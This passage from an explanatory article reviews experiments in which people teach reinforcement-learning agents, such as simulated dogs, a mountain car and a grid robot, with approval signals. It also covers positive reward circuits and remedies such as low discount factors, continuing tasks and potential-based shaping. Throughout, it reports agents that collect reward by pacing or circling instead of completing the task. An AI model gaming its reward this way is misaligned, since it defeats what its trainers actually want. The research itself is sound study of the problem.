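Ho and colleagues then added up the responses along a closed loop of six steps. The dog correctly goes up twice and right once, then turns down into the garden, goes down again, and steps left onto its starting tile. A teacher who labels each move would approve of the three steps along the path and the step out of the garden, and disapprove of the two moves onto garden tiles. The totals fit this pattern. The loop averaged +1.20, and 36 of the 39 people gave it a positive total, so a dog seeking treats would have done well to keep repeating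 it.

A teacher might start with generous rewards and withdraw them later, so the second experiment had 37 people each teach a single dog over eight "days". The dog made the same moves for everyone, whatever feedback it received. It wandered at random for two days, improved over the next three and performed perfectly on days six and seven. On the eighth day it walked the loop. By then, people were rewarding correct steps less, and the loop's average total had fallen to +0.67, though the total was still positive for 24 of the 37 people.

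Two perfect days may be too few for a teacher to finish withdrawing rewards. In the 2019 paper, Ho and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 41 new people and a dog that performed perfectly for seven days before it walked the loop. This time, the average total was +0.19, which they could not distinguish from zero, so people had withdrawn most of the incentive to walk this loop.

The teachers still praised the correct steps. The reward for a correct step before the last was about 0.65 at the end of the shorter experiment and about 0.43 at the end of the longer one. At 0.65 each, the loop's three correct steps total 1.95, so a teacher would need two shocks at nearly full strength just to cancel them. At 0.43 each, they total 1.29, which two somewhat firm scoldings would cancel. Ho and colleagues note that other loops may still have given a net positive reward. The dog walked only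 one loop on the test day, so we don't know how its teachers would have responded to pacing back and forth on the path.

### Teaching a learner that responds

The preprogrammed dogs never exploited anyone's rewards, so their teachers had no reason to suspect a problem. In their third set of experiments, Ho and colleagues replaced these dogs with programs that learned from people's feedback as they gave it. They ran three studies with 180 people each. Each person taught one learner for ten days, and a day ended when the learner reached the goal or had taken ten steps. People gave feedback with five buttons instead of a slider.

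Each person taught one of six programs, four of which were maximisers. Two of these learned the value of each step by trial and error, and two had a map of the board and planned ahead, using the rewards seen so far. In each pair, one program began with neutral estimates and the other with optimistic ones, which made it try steps it hadn't taken yet. The remaining two programs were action-signalling learners. One considered all 2,592 policies possible on this board and treated them as equally likely. The other considered only the 398 policies that would be best if every tile were simply good, bad or neutral.

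Before recruiting anyone, Ho and colleagues used simulated teachers to check that all six programs could learn the task in the time available. A teacher that gave a high reward for entering the house from the path, and otherwise only punished steps into the garden or backwards along the path, succeeded with every program. A teacher that also rewarded each correct step succeeded mainly with the action-signalling learners.

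The human teachers' results resembled those of the second simulated teacher. By the last days, people had taught all six kinds of learner to stay on the path, but the maximisers often collected rewards there instead of going into the house. Ho and colleagues counted a day as a success if the learner finished in fewer than seven steps. In all three studies, people succeeded significantly more often with the action-signalling learners, and this advantage grew over the days.

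The three studies had the same outcome despite differences that could have mattered. In the first, the dogs moved at random 20% of the time, which might have hidden their strategy from the teacher. In the second, they never moved at random, so the teacher always saw the dog's current policy. The third repeated the first with a four-year-old boy called Alex, who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet. Teachers could only scold or praise him, with no shocks or treats.

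The teachers did not remove the loops once the learners were exploiting them. They could have fixed this by rewarding the intermediate steps less, but they rewarded those steps about as much for maximisers as for action-signalling learners. The rewards shrank by around 0.01 per day in two of the studies and 0.03 in the study without random moves, on the scale where treats count as 1. This happened with every kind of learner and was far too slow to help. In the first study, people even gave slightly larger rewards to the maximisers that planned ahead, which were the best at exploiting the loops.

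Those planners were also harder to teach than the maximisers that learned by trial and error. In the two dog studies, optimistic maximisers were harder to teach than neutral ones, so a better learning algorithm made the dog worse at what its teacher wanted. Ho and colleagues explain that the weaker maximisers sometimes completed the task because they got stuck on a policy that was good but did not earn the most reward.

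### Could inattention or kindness explain the loops?

Feedback that rewards a loop does not prove that the teacher was trying to communicate. A careless participant could reward a loop by accident, and a kind one could allow it because scolding a dog is unpleasant.

Participants were evidently watching the dog closely, but they still rewarded it for the loop. They had to answer comprehension questions correctly before the first experiment began and respond to every move before continuing. Only about 10% of responses were near the slider's starting position. In the eight-day experiment, participants also rated the dog's ability after each day, and their ratings had an average correlation of 0.95 with its true ability. They believed that their bonus depended on how the dog performed alone afterwards, so they had a reason to care.

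Trainers' general kindness doesn't explain the loop in the first experiment either. Feedback averaged -0.03 over all the moves, which is indistinguishable from zero, and people used the whole range of punishments. The loop's total reward was positive because of where the rewards fell. Even a trainer who disapproves exactly as much as they approve can therefore create such a loop, though a trainer who is generous overall will probably create more.

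When Ho and colleagues asked the 39 participants directly, 35 said that a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises than nothing at all. The instructions had also described the scale as balanced. People therefore probably didn't see a scolding as so much worse than praise is good that the loop would be unappealing to the dog. Ho and colleagues then counted the people who had "knowingly" created a loop. For a short loop between two path tiles, they required a reward in both directions. For a longer loop through the garden, they required the participant's own answers to imply that the dog would enjoy the sequence. By this test, 36 of the 39 had created at least one.

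The scale also mixed physical treatment with words, and people may use a biscuit as a reward but "good dog" as a message. Another experiment divided 80 people between two scales. One had a shock, a tap, a rub and a biscuit, and the other had two strengths of scolding and two of praise. Loops appeared in the feedback of 36 of the 40 people who used the physical scale and 35 of the 40 who used the verbal one.

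These controls address carelessness and kindness well, but they don't rule out a teacher who intends rewards as incentives and fails to add them up. Ho and colleagues mention that positive circuits are a common mistake even among people who understand reinforcement learning. When a programmer makes that mistake in a reward function, nobody concludes that the programmer was trying to communicate. The live experiments are a better test because the teacher could see the dog pacing. But a teacher who wanted to change the incentives would first have to work out why the dog was pacing, within a hundred steps at most. A teacher who never worked it out would have behaved just like one who was sending messages.

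Knox and Stone's trainers became more negative when the agent took future reward into account, which seems to conflict with the results of Ho and colleagues, but the two studies measured different things. Knox and Stone compared the total amounts of approval and disapproval, while Ho and colleagues tracked the reward for the same correct steps over time. A trainer who always gives +1 for a right move and -1 for a wrong one will be more negative overall if the agent makes more wrong moves. Some of Knox and Stone's trainers probably did adapt, as the remark about the punishment key suggests, but the totals don't distinguish them from trainers who kept to a fixed rule while the agent made more mistakes.

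Ho and colleagues' own data also pose a difficulty for the communicative reading. They sorted the 39 participants in the first experiment by feedback pattern. Fifteen rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones, as the action-signalling model assumes. Another 16 rewarded nearly any step onto a path tile, including steps away from the house. Most of those 16 had mentioned the house when asked to describe the task, so they had not misunderstood the goal. They may have wanted to teach the dog to stay on the path before teaching it where to go. Or they may have assumed that the dog could tell path from garden, and used their feedback to comment on the kind of tile. Either way they were communicating, but about places, and a learner that treats the feedback as an evaluation of the last move will misinterpret it. If the corridor trainer gave +1 for a step right from cell 3 and then +1 for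 a step left from the same cell, the Bayesian learner would be back at 50% for each direction.

The learner that considered only 398 policies was closer to how these people thought, because its design assumed that the teacher had opinions about tiles. It was slower to train than the learner without that assumption. At first it treated the praise as evidence that the path itself was valuable, and its teachers had to show it that only the house counted.

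## Why an agent that maximises approval may circle and never finish

The dogs that paced along the path instead of entering the house were following their teachers' rewards correctly, because pacing earned more than finishing. Whether looping earns more in a given task depends on the rewards around the loop, the reward for finishing and the discount factor. In a small task, a reader can calculate this by hand.

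### What makes a circuit positive

If a sequence of actions returns the agent to its starting state and pays r₀, r₁, …, rₙ₋₁ along the way, it is a positive circuit when

r₀ + r₁ + … + rₙ₋₁ > 0

The discount factor doesn't appear in this definition. Whether a positive circuit exists depends on the rewards and the layout of the task, so one can exist even if the agent never follows it. Standing still also counts as a circuit of one step. In the corridor, a bump against the wall leaves the agent in cell 1, and this circuit would become positive if the trainer pressed the approval key at that moment by mistake.

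In tasks with continuous positions and speeds, an agent rarely returns to exactly the same state. Knox and Stone therefore also count it as circling when the agent keeps returning to the same small region by slightly different routes.

To find out what a circuit is worth to an agent that repeats it, take the discounted reward for one lap:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁

The second lap brings the same rewards n steps later, so it is worth γⁿG, the third is worth γ²ⁿG, and so on. For γ below 1, the laps add up to

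G / (1 − γⁿ)

When the discount factor γ is 1, reward from later laps counts as much as reward from the first, so the total from circling grows without limit if each lap earns a net positive reward. Any route that ends at the goal has a finite total, because reward stops there. An agent that maximises the undiscounted sum will therefore never finish if it can reach such a circuit, however large the reward for finishing.

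Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates this with a bicycle on a short track. Each step loses 1 point, and the last one, into the goal, earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for every earlier step in the right direction. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back still loses 1, so a round trip gains 1 point. After 101 round trips, the agent has earned more than the goal gives. Raising the goal reward to 1,000 would only raise the number of round trips needed to exceed it. The agent would still have no reason to finish now, because it could always make one more round trip and collect the 1,000 afterwards.

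When γ is below 1, the loop's value is finite but can still be very large. Knox and Stone give the example of a circuit with an average reward of 0.5 per step. If the agent starts at a randomly chosen state on the circuit, its expected reward at every step is 0.5, so its expected return at γ = 0.99 is 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50. At least one state must therefore have a return of 50 or more. For any circuit, dividing the average reward per step by 1 − γ gives a quick estimate of the return that reaching the goal must exceed.

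### Solving the corridor

Suppose the agent has reached cell 4, one step from the goal. If it steps right, it receives +1 and the episode ends. If it steps left, it receives -0.5, but it can then step right from cell 3 for +1 and be back in cell 4. Repeating this forever pays

−0.5 + γ − 0.5γ² + γ³ − … = (γ − 0.5) / (1 − γ²)

Finishing gives a reward of 1, so the agent turns back if the loop is worth more than 1. That happens when γ² + γ > 1.5, or when γ is above about 0.82. At γ = 0.8 the loop is worth 0.83, so the agent finishes. The loop is worth 2.1 at γ = 0.9 and 24.6 at γ = 0.99.

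The trainer could try to make the goal more attractive by rewarding the last step more. At γ = 0.99, that step would need an extra reward of about 23.6 on top of its usual +1. If each key press is worth 1, the trainer would have to press the approval key 25 times, quickly enough for the agent to credit every press to that step. At γ = 0.999, it would take about 250 presses.

Before it starts pacing, the agent walks right three times from cell 1, because each step brings +1 and no penalty. It turns around only in cell 4, where another step to the right would end the approval. The trainer sees three correct moves, then a retreat, then another correct move, which it must approve under its own rule. From then on, the trainer approves of every second step and disapproves of the others, and the agent gains 0.5 per round trip.

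The size of the penalty for stepping back determines whether the agent gets trapped. The table shows what happens if the trainer still gives +1 for each step right but responds differently to a step left.

| Signal for a step back | The agent loops if γ is above | Value of the loop at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0 | 100 |
| 0 | 0.62 | 49.7 |
| −0.5 | 0.82 | 24.6 |
| −0.9 | 0.97 | 4.5 |
| −1 | never | −0.5 |

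The first row describes a trainer who praises any movement on the path, roughly as 16 of the 39 people in Ho and colleagues' first experiment did. With such a trainer, any agent that values future reward at all will keep pacing back and forth.

In the last row, a step back loses as much as a step forward gains, so the agent never benefits from looping. For any γ below 1, each round trip leaves the agent slightly worse off. At γ = 1, a round trip makes no difference, so the agent has no reason to finish now instead of a thousand trips later.

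Whether the agent loops depends on the size of the penalty relative to the praise. At γ = 0.99, the penalty has to be at least 97% of the praise to break the loop. A trainer who dislikes punishing could therefore also break it by leaving the penalty at 0.5 and lowering the praise for every correct step to 0.5.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

Programmers encountered positive circuits before anyone connected them with human trainers. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. According to *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model* (2024), the goal was 1,000 metres from the start, and the agent used one neural network to balance and another to steer.

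In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. They recognised that their reward function reinforced this behaviour.

A bicycle on a circle gets closer to a distant goal for half of each lap and moves away from it for the other half. If the agent were rewarded in proportion to the metres gained and not penalised for the metres lost, a lap with a radius of 50 metres would earn about 100 metres' worth of reward. After ten laps, the agent would have earned as much as by riding all the way to the goal, and it could keep circling to earn more. This corresponds to the second row of the corridor table, where moving away carries no penalty and looping becomes worthwhile at a γ of only 0.62.

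Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of added rewards to rewards that are not "potential-based", meaning they don't correspond to changes in a score attached to each state. A programmer can check a written rule for this before training, but a person who responds to one move at a time has no rule to check and may not know the total of the signals they give around a loop.

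### Nineteen trainers' models on a hill

Since nearly all trainers give more approval than disapproval, Knox and Stone suspected that human reward would be full of positive circuits. They argued that an agent learning from human reward in an episodic task with a goal would do better with a low discount factor. They first reported two experiments on this in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012) and analysed both further in their longer article.

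The first experiment reused the sessions of the 19 people who had taught TAMER agents to drive the mountain car out of its valley. Knox and Stone fitted a human reward model to the first 20 episodes of each person's session and then froze it. A new agent learned from the model's predictions as if they were ordinary reward. It trained for 4,000 episodes at each of 15 discount factors between 0 and 1, and Knox and Stone measured its performance over the last 500. They stopped any episode that reached 400 steps, so the worst possible score was -400.

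The agents got the worst possible score under all 19 models at γ = 1, and under 18 of them at γ = 0.99. With the same models, they drove much better at low discount factors.

The agents that never reached the top also collected more reward. Under all 19 models, the predicted human reward per episode was higher at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. Under 16 of them, every discount factor that led to the worst possible driving also brought in more reward than any discount factor that led to better driving. The other three models broke this pattern by 15% or less. This is good evidence that the agents' task performance collapsed because they had become better at their learning objective, not because they had failed to learn.

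Knox and Stone watched the agents for only five of the 19 models at γ = 1. Each one kept repeating roughly the same circuit of positions and speeds until the episode ran out. They argue that the result at γ = 1 doesn't depend on their choice of learning algorithm, because once an agent has found a repeatable sequence with a net gain, no policy that finishes can have a higher return. For discount factors between 0 and 1, they accept that a different algorithm might have found policies with more reward.

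At γ = 1, the agents drove well for a period that varied by model, and then performance fell quickly to the minimum. The corridor suggests that this happens because an agent has to learn the value of looping by trial and error. Early on, its estimate for looping may be lower than its estimate for finishing. But at γ = 1 the estimate for looping has no upper limit, so it can keep rising until looping looks better. A designer who stopped the test early would have concluded that the agent had learned the task.

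One weakness of this experiment is that the trainers had given their feedback to myopic agents. They had probably adapted to an agent that responded to each signal directly, and might have given different rewards to one that planned ahead. The trainers also couldn't respond to the circling, because they had already finished and the models were frozen. But freezing the models kept the rewards the same while the discount factor changed, so differences in the trainers' behaviour can't explain the results.

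### Forty-two trainers and a thirsty robot

For their second experiment, Knox and Stone recruited 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and kept the data from 42. The trainers had to teach the agent, a simulated robot frog, to find water "as fast as possible" in a grid of 30 cells. The shortest route took 19 steps, and each step lasted about 0.8 seconds.

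Each trainer first steered the robot to the water three times and then practised training it, so they knew the task well enough to teach it. They used one key for reward, worth +1, and another for punishment, worth -1, and could press either key repeatedly to send a stronger signal. Knox and Stone didn't tell the trainers these values, but promised 25% more pay to the half whose robots performed best. The session that counted ended when the robot had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps (about four minutes).

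Knox and Stone randomly assigned each person to a robot with a discount factor of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. The robots were otherwise identical. Each had a map of the grid and learned a model of human reward from its trainer's signals. It used both to recalculate the value of every cell about 40 times per step, a method called *value iteration*. Its behaviour was therefore close to the best possible for the current reward model, and any change in the rewards affected that behaviour within a few steps.

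A planner like this can find a loop quickly. Suppose it has the corridor's complete reward table, with γ = 0.99 and all values starting at 0. After one round of updates, every cell from 1 to 4 has a value of 1, the reward for a step right. After the second round, cell 3 is worth 1 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.99. In the third round, the planner compares its two options at cell 4. Finishing is worth 1, and stepping back is worth -0.5 + 0.99 × 1.99 = 1.47, so from then on it turns back. At the robot's speed of one round every 20 milliseconds, the three rounds would take 60 milliseconds.

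The trainers' success fell steadily as the discount factor rose. Knox and Stone compared how many robots reached the water all five times. The difference between γ = 0 and γ = 1 had a p-value of 0.0006, meaning that a difference at least that large would arise about six times in 10,000 if the discount factor had no effect. The p-value was 0.0325 between γ = 0 and γ = 0.9, and 0.4444 between γ = 0 and γ = 0.7.

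With these group sizes, the three p-values correspond to success for 10 of 10 robots at γ = 0, 7 of 8 at γ = 0.7, 5 of 10 at γ = 0.9 and 1 of 7 at γ = 1. The difference between γ = 0 and γ = 1 is convincing even with so few people. The result for γ = 0.9 is weaker, because it would not be significant after a standard correction for three comparisons. The result for γ = 0.7 shows no significant difference, although a group of eight could easily miss a moderate one.

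The grid has so few states that Knox and Stone could test each finished reward model for positive circuits. Of the 42 models, 35 (83.3%) had at least one. The preview of results in their longer article gives 86.6%, which is a misprint. If these 35 robots had maximised the undiscounted sum of future reward, none would have gained anything by going to the water.

All ten models trained at γ = 0 contained a positive circuit, yet all ten robots reached the water five times. The circuits did no harm because a myopic robot doesn't add up the rewards around a loop.

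The models were the robots' estimates of human reward, so a circuit in a model does not prove that the trainer rewarded every step of it. The models generalised slightly between neighbouring cells, and the robot credited each key press to what it had been doing 0.15 to 0.4 seconds earlier. A late press, or praise that spilled over from the next cell, could turn a neutral circuit into a positive one. The circuit's origin made no difference to the robot, and any system that learns a model of human reward will introduce some errors of this kind.

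Both experiments used tiny tasks, and the grid-world groups had 7 to 10 people. Both also used the same mapping of keys to +1 and -1, and Knox and Stone warn that a different mapping, interface or set of instructions might have changed the results qualitatively. The small groups are less of a worry because Ho and colleagues' planning agents also paced along the path in live experiments with a different interface and hundreds of teachers.

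### Whether trainers can punish their way out

In principle, a trainer can prevent the loop. In the corridor, it is enough to penalise each step back as much as they reward a step forward. People training Knox and Stone's robots had a reason to change their approach, because an overly generous trainer could see the robot wander around without reaching the water.

Some trainers seem to have adapted. Besides the shift towards punishment at the highest discount factors, seven trainers produced reward models without any positive circuits. One had a robot with γ = 0.7, and two each had robots with γ = 0.9, 0.99 and 1. None had a myopic robot, whose behaviour would have given them no reason to avoid circuits. We would expect this pattern if people were learning from the robot's behaviour, but seven is a small number. If the seven were scattered at random among the 42 trainers, there would still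 be about a one in eight chance that none of them had a myopic robot.

At each discount factor where some robots never reached the water, those robots had all received a higher ratio of positive to negative reward than any robot that did reach it. The ratio separating the two groups fell as the discount factor rose, so trainers had to give proportionally less positive reward to succeed. The higher ratios among the robots that never reached the water would be hard to explain without positive circuits.

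But the ratio may be partly a result of failure. A robot that has found a positive circuit spends the rest of the session collecting more approval than disapproval, which raises its ratio further. Knox and Stone also note that the most generous trainers at high discount factors drop out of comparisons limited to successful robots. The ratios of the successful trainers therefore fall as γ rises, even if no trainer changes their behaviour.

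Giving more punishment overall is also not enough. About half of the trainers who gave more negative than positive reward still created a positive circuit. In the corridor, a trainer could give -10 for every bump against the wall and end the session with a large negative total, but the loop between cells 3 and 4 would still give the agent 0.5 per round trip. The penalties have to fall on the steps that make up each loop in the task. The seven trainers who avoided positive circuits had all given less than 63 units of positive reward for every 100 of negative reward, far from what most people do without instructions on how to train.

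Knox and Stone doubted from the start that people could adapt enough, because avoiding every positive circuit might be "severely unnatural". Their results are consistent with this, although the trainers had only a few minutes and were not told how the robot used their signals. An experienced trainer, or one who had read about positive circuits, might do much better. Longer practice alone may not be enough, since Ho and colleagues' teachers did not remove the loops.

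A designer could also change how the agent converts key presses into numbers. If the corridor trainer's disapproval counted double, each step back would receive a reward of −1 and the agent would no longer gain by circling. But no single multiplier works for every trainer, because trainers differ so much in how often they punish. Making every signal negative, with approval as a milder penalty, would rule out loops with a positive total reward for all trainers.

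Knox and Stone reject giving the robot only penalties because this assumes that every way of ending the episode is good. If the robot can also end the episode by falling into a pit, and the pit is closer than the water, it may get the highest return by walking into the pit.

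## Changing what the agent maximises

Most trainers won't balance praise and criticism around every loop, so the designer may have to change what the agent does with their signals. The agent can ignore future rewards, treat the goal as the start of another round, receive only rewards that cancel around a loop, or take each signal as a comparison with its usual behaviour. Each of these changes can stop the corridor agent from pacing, but they suit different trainers.

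### Ignoring the future

The simplest change is to set γ at or near zero. In cell 4, a myopic agent goes right because it gives little or no weight to the reward it could get later by pacing.

Designers were already using lower discount factors (γ) with human reward before anyone explained why. Knox and Stone collected the discount factors of earlier systems that learned from live human reward and found values of 0.7, 0.75 and 0.9. The exception was the system by Pilarski and colleagues, which used 5-millisecond steps. When the reward comes from a program, designers rarely choose a γ below 0.9.

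The discount factor doesn't have to be zero. The corridor agent finishes at any γ below about 0.82, although this limit depends on how the trainer responds to backward steps. At γ = 0.7, a reward three steps away keeps about a third of its value, so the agent can look a little way ahead.

The drawback of a myopic agent is that the trainer has to teach it every step. Suppose the trainer gives +1 for reaching cell 5 and nothing else. An agent with γ = 0.9 can work backwards from this one reward and learn that going right is worth 1 in cell 4, 0.9 in cell 3, 0.81 in cell 2 and 0.73 in cell 1. A myopic agent learns only that going right is good in cell 4. In the other cells it predicts zero for both moves, so it has no reason to prefer either. Knox and Stone describe this as micromanagement, because the trainer can tell the agent what to do in each situation but not what the task is for. The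 benefit for the designer is a much easier learning problem.

A myopic agent also can't find a better route than the one its trainer had in mind. If something blocks that route, the agent keeps trying the blocked step until the trainer teaches it another one.

Myopia doesn't remove every loop either. If the trainer praises any movement along the corridor, both moves have a predicted reward of +1, and the agent wanders. If mistaken signals make right look best in cell 2 and left look best in cell 3, the agent paces between the two cells. But the trainer can break that loop with a few signals in one cell, because those signals don't have to outweigh a long stream of future approval.

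### Making the goal lead back to the start

In an episodic task, an agent that expects a lot of future approval loses it by reaching the goal, because the episode ends there. The designer can remove this loss by turning the task into a continuing one, in which the step into cell 5 leads back to cell 1. The agent then learns from a single endless task, even though the trainer still sees separate attempts.

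An agent that always goes right now earns +1 at every step, forever:

1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + … = 1 / (1 − γ)

No signal in the corridor is higher than +1, so at any γ below 1, no behaviour can earn more than going right. At γ = 0.9, going right is worth 10 and turning back in cell 4 to pace is worth 2.1. At γ = 0.99, the values are 100 and 24.6. At γ = 1, both totals are infinite, so the agent can't use them to choose between the two.

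A generous trainer does less damage here. Suppose the trainer becomes more generous and adds a constant c to every signal. In a continuing task, the return of every policy rises by the same amount:

c + γc + γ²c + … = c / (1 − γ)

Adding a constant c to every reward doesn't change which policy is best in a continuing task. In an episodic task, a policy that finishes after n steps gains c(1 − γⁿ) / (1 − γ), so a positive c favours policies that take longer. If the corridor's trainer added 0.5 to every signal, a step right would earn 1.5 and a step left would earn 0. The episodic agent would then start pacing at a γ of 0.62 instead of 0.82, while the continuing agent would still go right at every γ below 1.

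This argument applies to trainers who are equally generous everywhere, but a trainer who praises one step much more than the others can still create a trap. Suppose the step from cell 2 to cell 3 earns +5 and the other signals stay at +1 and -0.5. A full lap of the corridor then averages 2 points per step, but pacing between cells 2 and 3 averages 2.25. At γ = 0.99, an agent in cell 2 can earn about 226 by pacing and about 202 by doing laps. The remedy therefore requires the whole route to earn more per step, on average, than any loop along it. This is much easier for a trainer to achieve than avoiding positive circuits altogether.

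Knox and Stone point out that the designer could get the same effect in an episodic task by giving the goal a value equal to the discounted return the agent can expect from the start. In the corridor at γ = 0.9, entering cell 5 would then be worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 instead of 1. They consider this closer to the situation of an animal, which can look for other rewards when it finishes something.

### The same grid without an end

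Knox and Stone tested the idea by repeating their grid experiment with the robot returning to the start each time it reached the water. They first reported the results in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (2013). After exclusions, they had 107 trainers, with 20, 21, 20, 23 and 23 at discount factors of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 and 1, respectively.

Robots at every γ below 1 now succeeded at similar rates. At γ = 0.99, 19 of 23 reached the water five times within 300 steps, the highest rate of any group. At γ = 0.9, 14 of 20 did, compared with half in the episodic version. Even at γ = 1, which is unsuitable for a continuing task, 12 of 23 succeeded. The difference between γ = 1 and γ = 0.99 was only marginally significant (p = 0.0574), and no other pair of groups differed significantly. Knox and Stone describe the result at γ = 0.99 as the first known success in teaching a far-sighted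 agent through live human reward.

Generous feedback was also no longer linked to failure. In the episodic experiment, the robots that never reached the water had received the highest ratios of positive to negative reward. In the continuing version at γ = 0.9 and below, more successful robots had higher ratios, as one would expect in ordinary teaching, where a robot that does well earns more praise.

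A higher discount factor also helped when Knox and Stone tested the trained robots without their trainers. They took the robots that had succeeded, started them in ten cells off the shortest path, and gave them 100 steps to reach the water. At γ = 0.99, 18 of 19 robots succeeded from all ten cells. Robots trained at lower discount factors did worse. Some of that gap might exist because robots with different discount factors spent different amounts of time in those cells during training.

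In a harder test, they placed an obstacle on the shortest path, two cells below the water. They also set the predicted reward for moving into that cell to zero, since no trainer had commented on bumping into an obstacle there. At γ = 0.99, 9 of the 19 robots found another way to the water. One of 14 did so at γ = 0.9 and one of 12 at γ = 1. None did at a γ below 0.9.

Knox and Stone conclude that the far-sighted robots had learned something about the goal itself. But these robots had a map and could plan, so in the tests they may instead have been looking for a way back to the steps their trainers had praised. Suppose the corridor had a side room next to cell 2, where the trainer had never given a signal. At γ = 0.99, a step from the side room into cell 2 would be worth 0.99 × 100 = 99, because the praised route starts again there. The robot would leave the side room without knowing what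 was special about cell 5. Under either explanation, it can handle changes that a myopic robot could not.

The continuing version also has drawbacks. These robots constantly recalculated the value of every cell, which is impractical in a large task, and the remedy works much less well when the agent plans only around its current position. Knox and Stone therefore recommend myopic learning for current applications, but see far-sighted learning in continuing tasks as the more promising direction for research.

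### Why making every signal negative doesn't solve it

If every signal is negative, a nearby pit may give the agent its highest return even when the trainer approves of the whole route to the goal. Suppose approval counts as -0.1 and disapproval as -1. At γ = 1, a route of 19 approved steps, the length of the shortest route in Knox and Stone's grid, has a return of -1.9. Jumping into a pit one step away has a return of -1, so the agent prefers the pit.

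The trainer could make the penalty for the pit larger, but would have to know how much larger, which depends on the length of the route. Lowering all the signals by the same amount wouldn't help in a continuing task, because it doesn't change the best policy.

Knox and Stone compared the episodic and continuing versions of the task on a grid where a pit was closer to the start than the water was. Trainers could use both keys, and the robots planned over the whole grid at γ = 0.99. Robots in the continuing version were far more likely to reach the water ten times (p < 0.0001), although the groups had only 15 and 16 trainers. Making the task continuing therefore still helped when an attempt could end in the pit as well as at the water.

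### Rewards that cancel around a loop

If the task already has a programmed reward, the designer can add guidance in a form that provably leaves the best policy unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell start by giving each state s a score, Φ(s), which they call its potential. The agent then receives an extra reward for each move from s to s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The proof is to add up these extra rewards along any path:

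F₀ + γF₁ + γ²F₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹Fₙ₋₁ = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The intermediate potentials cancel: the first step contributes +γΦ(s₁), the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), and so on. If the path ends at a goal with a potential of 0, the total is −Φ(s₀). If the path never ends, but γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero and the total is again −Φ(s₀). Every policy's return from a given state therefore changes by the same amount, whether or not the agent reaches the goal.

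In the corridor, a natural potential is minus the distance to the goal: -4, -3, -2, -1 and 0. At γ = 0.9, a step right from cell 4 earns 0.9 × 0 + 1 = 1, and a step left earns 0.9 × (−2) + 1 = −0.8. The step back from cell 3 to cell 4 earns 0.9 × (−1) + 2 = 1.1. Pacing forever is then worth

(−0.8 + 0.9 × 1.1) / (1 − 0.9²) = 0.19 / 0.19 = 1

Finishing is also worth 1, so the extra rewards don't favour either choice. If the programmed reward adds 1 point for reaching cell 5, finishing is worth 2 and pacing is still worth 1.

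This loop is still a positive circuit by definition, because −0.8 + 1.1 is above zero. It does no harm as long as the agent uses the same discount factor as the formula. If the designer calculated the rewards with γ = 0.9 but the agent maximised its return at γ = 0.99, pacing would be worth about 14.5 and the agent would not finish. The designer also has to give every ending a potential of 0, because otherwise the total extra reward depends on when and where the episode ends.

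At γ = 1, this potential gives +1 for each step right and -1 for each step left. A trainer would have to keep the same balance to prevent the loop. For the bicycle, it would subtract as much for each metre lost as it added for each metre gained, so a full circle would earn nothing.

A potential works like height on a map. A walker who returns to the starting point has climbed as much as they have descended, whatever the route. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) formalises this comparison and shows that potential-based rewards correspond to a gradient on a graph of the task.

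Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that an added reward for moving between states may change the best policy in some task if it can't be written as a difference in potential. A designer who knows the task well may still be able to use other rewards without changing the best policy. The course notes *Reward Shaping* mention that the converse assumes complete freedom in how actions lead from one state to another, and that Jenner and colleagues later proved a similar result under weaker assumptions.

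These rewards can speed up learning even though they don't change what the agent should finally do. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proved that they have the same effect on learning as starting the agent's action values at the potentials. An agent that receives the rewards and one that starts with those values make the same updates throughout, and they behave identically under a broad class of rules for choosing actions. Good potentials therefore give the agent a head start by guiding its early attempts, and experience corrects for bad potentials.

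The method needs a programmed reward for the actual task. Without one, every policy in the corridor would have the same return, so the agent would have no basis for choosing between them. The method also needs someone to score states, while trainers normally respond to actions. When Knox and Stone used models of their trainers to score states in mountain car, the agent barely benefited.

### Turning any advice into a potential

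In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues tried to remove this restriction, so that a trainer could give any signals and the agent would still keep the guarantee. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), by Behboudian and colleagues, describes the 2015 method. The agent reverses the sign of the advice and learns a second set of action values from it while learning the task. These values serve as the potential, which now depends on the action as well as the state and changes over time.

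The learning rule moves each potential towards

Φ(s, a) = −advice(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′)

This rearranges to γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = advice(s, a), so the extra reward for each step equals the trainer's advice once the potentials have settled. For an agent that always goes right in the corridor, with γ = 0.9, Φ for going right is −1 in cell 4 and −1.9 in cell 3. The step from cell 3 to cell 4 then earns 0.9 × (−1) + 1.9 = 1, which is what the trainer gave.

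This method accepts any advice, but its guarantee does not hold. If the extra reward equals the advice, the agent receives the same rewards as if the designer had added the advice to the programmed reward, so the positive circuits return. The proof fails because the extra rewards now telescope to −Φ(s₀, a₀), which depends on the agent's first action, so they can change which action looks best.

An agent can correct for this by adding the potential back when it compares actions. It needs this correction even if all potentials start at zero, because they don't stay there. Harutyunyan and colleagues concluded that the agent could leave the correction out, since it makes no difference at zero, but Behboudian and colleagues showed in theory and in experiments that the method can then change the best policy. The survey *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026)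 reports that the correction also removed much of the method's benefit in Behboudian and colleagues' tests.

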